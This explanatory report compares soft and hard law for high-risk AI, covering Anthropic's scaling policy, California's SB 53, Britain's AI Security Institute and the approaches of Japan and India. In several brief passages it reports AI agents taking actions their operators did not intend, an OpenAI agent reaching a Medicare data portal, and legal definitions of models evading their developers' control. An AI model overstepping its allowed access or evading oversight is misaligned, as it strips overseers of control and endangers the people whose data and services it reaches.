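# Soft law and hard law for high-risk AI, and the role of AI safety institutes

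## What are soft law, hard law and high-risk AI?

Governments steer artificial intelligence (AI) partly through soft law, meaning pledges, guidelines and standards that they cannot directly enforce, and partly through hard law, meaning binding rules that a regulator or court can enforce. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, works under soft and hard law that cover much the same subject.

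In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company's main reason was that a developer who slows down alone falls behind while less responsible ones carry on. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and the promise to pause carried no legal penalty of its own. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and the end of May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

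California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers similar subjects but has different consequences. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*), requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing the framework that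 the law requires it to follow.

### Soft law and hard law

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, defines soft law as a programme that creates "substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". This definition allows for other kinds of pressure. An insurer can make compliance with a code a condition of cover, and a funder can make it a condition of a grant. A firm may also comply to protect its reputation or to avoid legislation. *Soft law 2.0*, an essay on the same research, gives the example of video-game publishers, who created their own rating system to keep the government from regulating their sector.

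Governments create soft law too, so it is broader than self-regulation by industry. The Arizona State team collected 634 AI soft-law programmes that appeared between 2001 and 2019, and the public sector had created 36 per cent of them. More than half of the 634 were recommendations or strategies, a quarter were statements of principle, and only 60 were technical standards. About 30 per cent publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The collection ends before companies began to publish safety frameworks for frontier models, so its proportions are a poor guide to the present. Governments have continued to write soft law since then. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced models, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes as voluntary. The same paper classes the AI principles of the Organisation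 for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which have 47 adherents, as soft law.

Hard law typically means the laws that legislatures pass and the regulations or policies that the executive branch adopts (*Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2026). Anyone who breaks such a rule may face a fine or have to stop the activity. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules, documents how loosely people use the phrase "AI regulation" for both hard and soft measures. The British government's 2023 policy, titled "a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", has no legally binding requirements. The EU AI Act, the European Union's broad AI law, is also called regulation, but it has financial penalties. People who mistake a voluntary scheme for a binding one may trust a product more than they should.

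### Degrees of hardness

The categories of soft law and hard law are too coarse to describe the instruments that governments and companies use. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000) rates rules on three dimensions instead. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

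Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three, since it binds residents, sets a clear limit, and leaves courts and agencies to apply it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances binds its parties to precise rules, but the parties delegated very little authority to apply them. In American antitrust law, the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" is vague, but it counts as hard law because courts have built up precedent that gives the phrase meaning. Abbott and colleagues therefore give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision.

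A vague rule does more harm when no court can enforce it. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 50 miles per hour decides in advance what drivers may not do. If it bans reckless driving instead, judges decide afterwards, case by case, what counts as reckless. Without judges, drivers would decide that for themselves.

Abbott and colleagues devised their scheme for international agreements, but it applies fairly well to AI rules because they used national statutes as their model of hard law. Only the rating for technical standards in this table is theirs. The other ratings are judgements based on their definitions.

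| Instrument | Example | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Anthropic's former commitment to pause | Low | Mixed | Low |
| Technical standard | An international standard on trustworthiness in AI | Low | High | Low |
| Statute without penalties | SB 53's duties for smaller frontier developers | High | High | Low to moderate |
| Statute with fines | SB 53's duties for large frontier developers | High | High on procedure, low on substance | High |

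Precision can vary widely within a single pledge. Anthropic's policy defined its earlier tiers of safeguards in detail but left the later ones largely undefined. Its capability thresholds were also more ambiguous than the company had expected. Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the available tests could not settle whether they had crossed it. No outside body could rule on the question, so Anthropic decided for itself, and it says it took the cautious course and applied the stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also had an escape clause, a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. States use the same device to soften binding treaties. The safety goals that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 carry even less obligation, since the company calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

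Technical standards are detailed because engineers use them as specifications or as a common basis for measurement. Firms are not required to follow them. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) places standards at the softer end of the spectrum, but notes that compliance becomes compulsory once a law incorporates the standard. Legislators can also give standards legal weight without making them compulsory. Under European law, a product that meets a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. SB 53 is looser. It requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its safety framework, but does not name any that the developer must meet.

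California's frontier AI law is a statute without penalties for smaller developers, because its penalty clause covers only large ones. A company that trains a frontier model but earns $500 million a year or less must still publish a transparency report with each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that legislators gave smaller companies a less stringent reporting duty, and the lack of a fine reduces their burden further. The duties still have some force, because the office reviews incident reports from companies of any size, and safety staff can sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation.

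Large developers face a binding duty, an official with power to sue, and a fine. Some of this legal force extends to voluntary commitments. A large developer can withdraw a promise about catastrophic risk, but it faces the same fine if it makes a materially misleading statement about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

A law's hardness is a poor measure of its strictness, and Abbott and colleagues deliberately distinguished the two. SB 53 is exact about deadlines, revenue and computing power, but it lets each developer set its own risk thresholds and choose its own safeguards. A pledge can therefore be more demanding than the statute. During drafting, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company that could have to pay it. Exact definitions also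 exclude some cases. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that an OpenAI case fell outside the law and that State Senator Scott Wiener considered this a mistake.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

"High-risk" can describe what an AI system is used for or what its underlying model is able to do. A high-risk use is one that a law or guideline singles out because errors can seriously harm people, as in hiring, credit or medical care. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates one such use, AI in employment decisions, and large parts of the EU AI Act also regulate uses. Even a simple statistical model can be high-risk in this sense if it screens job applicants, while a far more capable model that recommends films is not.

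Extreme risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from a frontier model, however most of its customers use it. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" for the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

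Capabilities of this kind are hard to regulate one application at a time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because they arise in training, carry over to every system built on the model, and are not visible from any single application. The same technology can raise both concerns. If a recruitment tool runs on a frontier model, one set of rules may apply to the employer's hiring decisions and another to the developer's model. Some harms fit neither description well. For example, a model's ability to generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, so the developer is best placed to prevent this harm, but it is not a mass-casualty event.

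Since the duties fall on different parties at different times, a country can choose hard law for one kind of risk and soft law for the other. Many countries lean towards binding rules on uses because frontier developers are based elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Most of these governments have little leverage over companies that train their models in the United States or China, but they can regulate the employers, banks and platforms that deploy AI at home, often through regulators that already supervise those firms. Their prohibitions target uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

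Even so, only 22 per cent of the provisions the team found are in binding law. That figure excludes company pledges and all military AI, and it counts a minor reporting duty the same as a sweeping ban, so it describes the form of civilian rules better than their effect.

There are also reasons for the opposite mix, with guidance for hiring tools and binding law for frontier models. Discrimination law already applies to an employer who uses a hiring tool, and a government may decide that guidance on how to comply is enough. Older law gives much less guidance on what a developer should check before releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and compensation after an attack would come too late for most victims. California's legislature gave a more practical reason for binding frontier developers. It found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks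 voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 treats the two kinds of risk separately. It overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but that clause would not affect a local rule on hiring like New York City's. California also regulates uses of AI through other laws. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that the state enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

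Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models to find out what they can do. Their official names vary, and Britain has renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Most are not regulators, and almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues examined lacks the power to act on what it finds.

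## Why do governments begin with voluntary measures?

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading American developers before release, but no statute requires the companies to cooperate. Ministers defended this arrangement before two parliamentary committees in 2026 and again on television in December, so Britain is a good source for supporters' own arguments for soft law.

Governments that begin with voluntary measures still support some regulation of AI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer of February 2026 that Britain wants to regulate "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An employer or a bank, for example, must obey data protection and equality law whatever software it uses. The voluntary measures mostly cover what developers do before they release a model.

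### Speed and expertise

Legislatures take years to write a law, while AI changes within months. American agencies often need more than a year to turn a proposed rule into a final one, according to Brookings' 2020 essay *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, Narayan doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit the technology's future (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript).

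Adam Thierer, an American critic of most technology regulation, made a more pragmatic case for soft law in 2022 on the blog Technology Liberation Front. Many members of both parties in Congress agreed that driverless cars needed a federal framework, but Congress repeatedly failed to pass one. Thierer argued that even people who want strict rules need a backup plan for the years when no bill passes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* notes that soft law on AI has developed far faster than hard law.

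Congress's deadlock also had political causes, and Thierer himself mentions opposition from unions and trial lawyers. A government with a parliamentary majority can move faster, and it can draft a law that doesn't need to be replaced each time the technology changes. British ministers did this for chatbots. The Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the live web nor put users in touch with each other. In February ministers were asking Parliament for a power to close that gap, and by May they had it in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as a minister told the Commons in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Soft law can also be slow, and the Brookings essay concedes that technical standards sometimes take years.

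Such a power leaves officials to fill in the detail, and they usually know less about a model than the company that built it. The Brookings essay argues that no government could sensibly staff agencies to write rules for every industry that uses AI. For most uses, the essay proposes that companies, academics and civil society groups develop the guidance together.

A government that knows little about AI may have more reason to require disclosure than to accept pledges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares forms of AI governance, finds that frontier companies' voluntary commitments combine the widest gap in knowledge with the weakest institutions. The companies define the risks, choose the tests and revise the commitments on their own, so a government that relies on these pledges will mostly learn what the companies choose to report.

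Ministers reply that a government can hire its own experts. Narayan told the human rights committee that Britain studies models before release through its institute and enforces existing law afterwards, which he called "an appropriate starting position". Chi Onwurah, an MP, then asked whether the government had finished a review of the gaps in AI regulation, which a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan had not seen any single review of that kind. His department had looked at online safety, found the chatbot gap and acted on it, but he could not speak for regulators outside his department. Dealing with harms one at a time is reasonable when people are already reporting them, but it is a poor way to find harms that have not yet affected anyone.

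### Rules that come too early

A law that fixes requirements for one technology can backfire if a better technology soon appears. The Brookings essay therefore recommends that soft law guide development first and that legislators draw on it once it has worked in practice. Its example is Wi-Fi, a standard that engineers improved for decades without a mandate. In 2020, American regulators opened new radio spectrum so that people could benefit fully from the latest version. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, calls soft law a "living laboratory", where governments can try out risk assessments or audits before making them compulsory. He traces several requirements of the EU AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019.

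The EU's experience also shows that a trial period can settle little. In 2023, four years after those guidelines, the EU "scrambled" to rework its planned Act for generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The technology has not slowed down since, so a government that waits for it to stabilize may wait indefinitely. It seems more sensible to legislate first on duties that are slow to become outdated, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, and to leave technical thresholds to standards. The Brookings essay suggests a similar split, with regulation for higher-level matters such as transparency and soft law for the rest.

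Thierer would rather let harms appear and then apply existing law, including consumer protection, product recalls and lawsuits. He thinks regulators should treat innovators as innocent until proven guilty. Narayan likewise told the human rights committee that British regulators mostly check compliance after release. Baroness Chakrabarti objected that medicines need approval before sale, and Narayan answered that AI is more like the internet than a medicine.

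His comparison works for a model that drafts letters, but it is weaker where harm can spread before anyone enforces the law. In May the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

### Investment and access

AI companies can choose where to build, and a start-up that needs permission before it can sell a product has to pay for the process before it earns revenue. A country with strict rules may lose such firms without knowing how many. In July, the business minister Blair McDougall gave the government's view to the Business and Trade Committee, saying he wanted "regulation that encourages innovation and, in turn, allows investment into industry" (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, transcript, 2026). The government was preparing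 a bill that would let regulators set up sandboxes, in which firms can test products under relaxed rules.

McDougall's own evidence suggests that regulation is only part of the problem. He said that Britain struggles most to attract investment when young companies need money to expand. He also gave an example of too little regulation holding investment back. Britain has no regulatory framework for autonomous vessels, and he expected greater legal certainty to bring investment. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

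The investment argument is mainly about firms that might build or use AI in Britain, so it has less force against a testing duty that would fall on a few American companies that train their models elsewhere. Ministers have another argument about those companies, that Britain has too little leverage to impose terms on them.

Narayan based this argument on two facts. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain access to models before release. Britain was the only country outside the United States that could evaluate the closed frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He credited "state capacity as the driver of the outcome rather than regulatory specification", meaning the expertise Britain had built up by working with the companies, and he saw no reason to risk a method that worked.

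On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He worried that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if there were a new regulator.

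Narayan's first fact is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only the EU, of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, requires developers to evaluate their models. Keeping access voluntary also doesn't protect Britain from losing it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks. Britain had passed no testing law that could have provoked the delay. Narayan himself called the institute's access "very tenuous".

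Byrne responds to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe could similarly use trade and the size of its market to shape developers' safety practices. The government seemed to agree with Byrne in October, when it proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), who opposes the idea, writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. It would apply to developers whose models matter to critical services such as energy. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law.

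Reynolds's fear still has some basis. Regulation has kept some models out of Europe or delayed them, though mostly through data protection law, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). Whether a testing duty would drive a company away depends on what the duty costs and how much the company earns in the country.

### Why extreme risk is different

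Most of the case for soft law depends on a government being able to correct its mistakes. If guidance on hiring software proves too weak, some job applicants are harmed, but Parliament can then tighten the rules. A government cannot rely on correcting a mistake later if that mistake could allow an attack that kills thousands of people. Many people who accept soft law for most AI therefore still want binding rules for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed such rules. Britain has not, though its ministers accept part of the reasoning.

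A release itself can also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters and run it, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. *Guardrails for growth* names ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including safeguards for irreversible releases and a power to halt deployment. When an MP asked Narayan about a government report that mentions existential harm, he called such harm improbable but said that "even if the probability is low, you want to take it seriously".

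Narayan reached a different conclusion from the committee. Asked whether Britain could prevent a release, he replied "We cannot stop those models", and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. He therefore wanted the country to prepare for the risks. This is a good objection to anyone who expects a British statute to keep dangerous models out of the world, but a weaker one to a law that only delays the most capable models, because even a few months could help defenders repair their systems.

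The harm from extreme risks also falls largely on outsiders. A company that buys a poor hiring tool can complain, switch supplier or sue. But people who die in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have been customers of its developer, so the developer has no business of theirs to lose. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If an accident might cause $500 billion of damage and the developer is worth $50 billion (both figures are invented), the developer has no financial reason to consider nine-tenths of the loss, however good the courts are.

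The practical objection to regulation is also weaker for frontier models. The Brookings essay expressed doubt that agencies could oversee every use of AI, but few companies build these models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that only 16 companies signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Narayan named three whose closed models the institute tests. One agency could keep track of that many companies, but it would have more trouble with open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can modify.

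Finally, a careful firm loses ground to its competitors, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. A binding rule removes this disadvantage by delaying every firm it covers. Firms outside the government's reach can still gain, so the argument supports international rules even more strongly than national ones. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Britain plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

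### When compliance pays

A simple model shows how these considerations affect a company that cares only about money. It complies with a rule or a pledge if

c ≤ r + pF

where c is the cost of compliance, r is the loss of reputation if it does not comply, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of that penalty. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that more thorough testing would cost a developer $20 million and that breaking its word would cost $5 million in reputation. Under a mere pledge there is no penalty, so the company saves $15 million by breaking it.

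Now add a fine of $1 million with a 50 per cent chance of enforcement. The right side rises to 5 + 0.5 × 1 = $5.5 million, and the company still ignores the rule. Better enforcement would not help, because even if the fine were certain, the total would be only $6 million. With a 50 per cent chance of enforcement, the fine would have to be $30 million to change the company's decision.

A power to halt a release works differently from a fine because the penalty grows with the value of the product. Suppose the model earns $10 million in profit a day and a regulator can suspend it for 30 days on top of the $1 million fine. The total penalty would be $301 million, and the company would comply even if the chance of a halt were only one in twenty.

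The result depends heavily on how much of the company's market the regulator controls:

| Invented case, with a 50 per cent chance of enforcement | Expected loss from not complying | Does the company spend $20m to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge without a penalty | $5m | No |
| Fine of $1m | $5.5m | No |
| Fine and 30-day halt worldwide | $155.5m | Yes |
| Fine and 30-day halt in a market with 20 per cent of its profit | $35.5m | Yes |
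| Fine and 30-day halt in a market with 3 per cent of its profit | $10m | No |

The last row is an example of the leverage problem. The small country could still make compliance the cheaper choice if it could suspend the model for 97 days. The company could threaten to leave, but it would then give up about $110 million of profit a year to avoid a cost of $20 million, so the threat would probably be a bluff. The threat would be more believable if compliance delayed the release everywhere by a month, at a cost of $300 million. Reynolds's warning is therefore more plausible for a long approval process than for a short test that runs alongside the developer's own.

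In the model, a common rule also reduces the penalty needed to make a firm comply. Suppose that $12 million of the $20 million cost of compliance is business lost to rivals that skip the tests. If the rule binds the rivals too, compliance costs the firm only $8 million. A fine of $6 million is then enough, whereas a firm acting alone would have needed a threatened penalty of $30 million.

In practice, staff may resign over a broken promise, or a chief executive may care about safety for its own sake. A breach doesn't damage a company's reputation if nobody finds out. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and companies that expect it to hesitate will put p close to zero. Even with these complications, a fine that is small compared with the cost of compliance, as California's may be, adds little to a pledge.

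### Threats of legislation, and excuses for delay

A government can strengthen a pledge without passing a law if companies believe that breaking the pledge will lead to one. The threat of a law then replaces the penalty in the inequality. If L is what the law would cost the company and q is the amount by which breaking the pledge raises the chance of that law, the company keeps its pledge when c ≤ r + qL. With the invented values L = $100 million and q = 0.2, the right side is $25 million, so the company spends the $20 million on testing. The video-game publishers who created their own rating system were responding to this kind of pressure.

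The mechanism is fragile because each company decides for itself whether to keep its pledge, while a law would burden the whole industry. If one company's breach raises the chance of legislation by only 4 percentage points, the right side falls to $9 million and the company breaks its pledge, hoping that the others keep theirs. A small group of firms that watch one another can sustain voluntary pledges better than a large industry can. The government must also refrain from legislating if the companies keep their pledges, because otherwise they have no reason to spend the money.

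British ministers maintained the threat of legislation for much of 2026. In July Narayan said that he was "not at all ruling out" a statutory basis for testing. In September a government spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always ...", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Reynolds weakened the threat considerably in December by saying publicly that Britain could not legislate alone and might lose access if it tried. This gave companies good reason to lower their estimate of q.

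Critics have the opposite worry, that pledges reduce the pressure for a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Britain's record partly supports this worry. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a July 2025 answer in which the minister Feryal Clark promised that "the Government will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment. Seventeen months later, Reynolds was arguing against a law.

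The pledges may not have caused the delay, since the country changed its prime minister in the meantime and American policy on access to models also shifted. But the officials' fear about the institute shows one way a voluntary scheme can obstruct the law that might replace it. The more valuable the institute's access becomes, the more a government risks by passing a law that offends the companies granting it.

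Soft law has served as a basis for binding rules elsewhere. The EU reused its ethics guidelines, and California made it a legal duty to follow a practice that the large developers had already adopted. A government that wants the same result could announce which event or date would lead it to legislate. In his written answer of February 2026, Narayan said only that the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed", which leaves ministers free to decide what counts as enough evidence.

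## How do Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and Australia govern AI without broad binding rules?

Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and Australia have no broad AI law that a regulator can enforce with fines. Their governments publish guidance on how to develop and use AI, and rely on older laws to punish harm. The five countries differ mainly in why a company would follow the guidance. A Japanese firm may follow it to avoid displeasing a ministry, and a Singaporean firm may do so to get a test report it can show customers. In November 2026 Australia's government announced that it would impose binding duties on frontier developers, after an OpenAI agent gained access to a Medicare data portal.

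### Britain

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. The paper left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields instead of creating a new regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority covers finance and Ofcom covers online platforms. The principles are not binding, so a regulator can penalise a company only for breaking a law it already enforces.

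The arrangement is older than the white paper. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient in 2018. By 2021 the government itself acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another and that firms might face overlapping demands. Four regulators had formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum a year earlier to avoid such problems. In 2022 ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". This was sensible advice for lending or hiring, but it gave no regulator a reason to examine what a frontier model might do before anyone in its sector had used it.

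Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to fill that gap with binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a new law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill. In July 2026, Schwab and colleagues counted 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include frontier models. Twelve are binding, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

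Some British guidance influences firms more than its legal form suggests. In 2026 financial authorities issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. The statement is soft law, but the same authorities supervise banks, so a bank that ignores it can expect questions at its next meeting with them.

In September the government began to consider firmer protections against autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Over the summer, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had taken actions that their operators did not intend. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that established security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Together,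 these statements make a fairly strong case for binding rules on whoever runs the agents, since the operators' precautions had fallen short and the victims had already met their standards. A law that covered only companies would not have applied to the AI Security Institute, which is a government body.

Narayan instead emphasised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require organisations that run critical services, such as health, energy and transport, to manage cyber threats. Ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections through a statutory code of practice, an existing assessment framework or technical guidance. These measures would mostly help potential victims defend themselves.

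The government went further on 12 October, when it said ministers would examine how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A legal duty to report near misses would be new, since Schwab and colleagues found no binding one in any of their twenty jurisdictions. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No British regulator can yet enforce that instruction, but the amendment ministers proposed the same month would begin to change this by creating powers to inspect and penalise foreign AI companies.

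Coordination of AI policy has moved towards the centre of government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the white paper, but the Cabinet Office issued the September statement and led the October one. A Prime Minister's AI Taskforce now leads the wider work. Neither statement gave a date for a law on frontier developers or named an event that would lead to one.

### The Dumfries House Principles

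The newest soft law for frontier AI companies also comes from Britain, though the government did not write it. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. After two months of confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, which organises policy discussions, published ten principles on 4 December. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they call for AI to serve people and the environment, for companies to share its benefits fairly, and for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. They also call for models to be "safe, honest and transparent by design".

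It is unclear how far the companies have committed themselves. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists them only as participants who helped to develop the text. This matters because a company that only helped to develop the text has not promised to follow it.

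The foundation says the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". They have no legal force, and a phrase such as "prudence at the frontier" is too vague to show whether a particular release breaches it. At most, they slightly increase the damage to its reputation that a company risks by behaving recklessly. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers still had to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring the system.

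### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 contains no fines. It requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's AI policies, but does not define what cooperation requires. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice, but the Act sets no penalty for companies that ignore the advice. In practice, the Act works much more like soft law than like California's SB 53, which lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from large developers.

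The Act created the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of cabinet ministers chaired by Japan's prime minister, to coordinate policy. The Cabinet adopted the first national plan under the Act in December 2025. The economy and communications ministries published guidelines in 2024 that give companies more detailed advice. Laws on personal data, copyright and crime still apply, with their own penalties.

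The state demands more when it is the customer. Under a 2026 guideline on generative AI, ministries use check sheets to require testing from their suppliers. They verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. Schwab and colleagues coded every provision of this guideline as a requirement. The guideline creates no duty that a court would enforce, but a supplier that refuses to comply can lose the contract.

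Ministries also have influence over companies that sell them nothing. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which named no supplier, though everyone understood which one officials meant. This is one anonymous person's account, but experts described something similar in Chile, where shopping websites began to identify their chatbots as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. Such pressure probably works best on companies that need a ministry's goodwill for other reasons, and an American frontier developer may need that goodwill less than a Japanese telecoms company does.

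The Act has no provision for turning official advice into binding orders. If a company ignored official advice after a serious incident, ministers would have to use another law or ask parliament for a new one. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI by the end of July 2026, and none of them was in hard law.

### India

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published India's AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines contain seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and advise against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing law for most harms, including the Information Technology Act, the 2023 data protection law and criminal law, and recommend targeted amendments where it falls short. They also propose an AI Governance Group, advised by a committee of experts, to coordinate the ministries and regulators.

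The government made one such amendment three months later, in February 2026. It tightened the duties of online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, over AI-generated material. An intermediary that fails to act can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. That could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine, but the threat applies to the companies that carry the material, not to the developer whose model produced it.

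This is the only binding Indian instrument among the nine that Schwab and colleagues found. The guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions by autonomous systems, and a committee of the Reserve Bank of India proposed adversarial testing and independent audits for AI in finance. Britain's financial authorities wrote directly to the firms they supervise, but the Indian committee only made recommendations to the central bank, so its proposals will have little force until the bank adopts them.

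India is also the only one of the twenty jurisdictions to leave out some penalties by design. The guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies can report without fear of punishment, and the Reserve Bank's committee recommended tolerance for banks that disclose problems in good faith. The reasoning is that a company may hide its mistakes if it expects a fine. But a company also loses nothing by hiding them under this approach, so the database will depend on how much firms value learning from one another.

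### Singapore

Singapore's government has put more effort into showing companies how to test AI than into telling them what result to achieve. It published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and added versions for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. All the frameworks are voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, leads this work.

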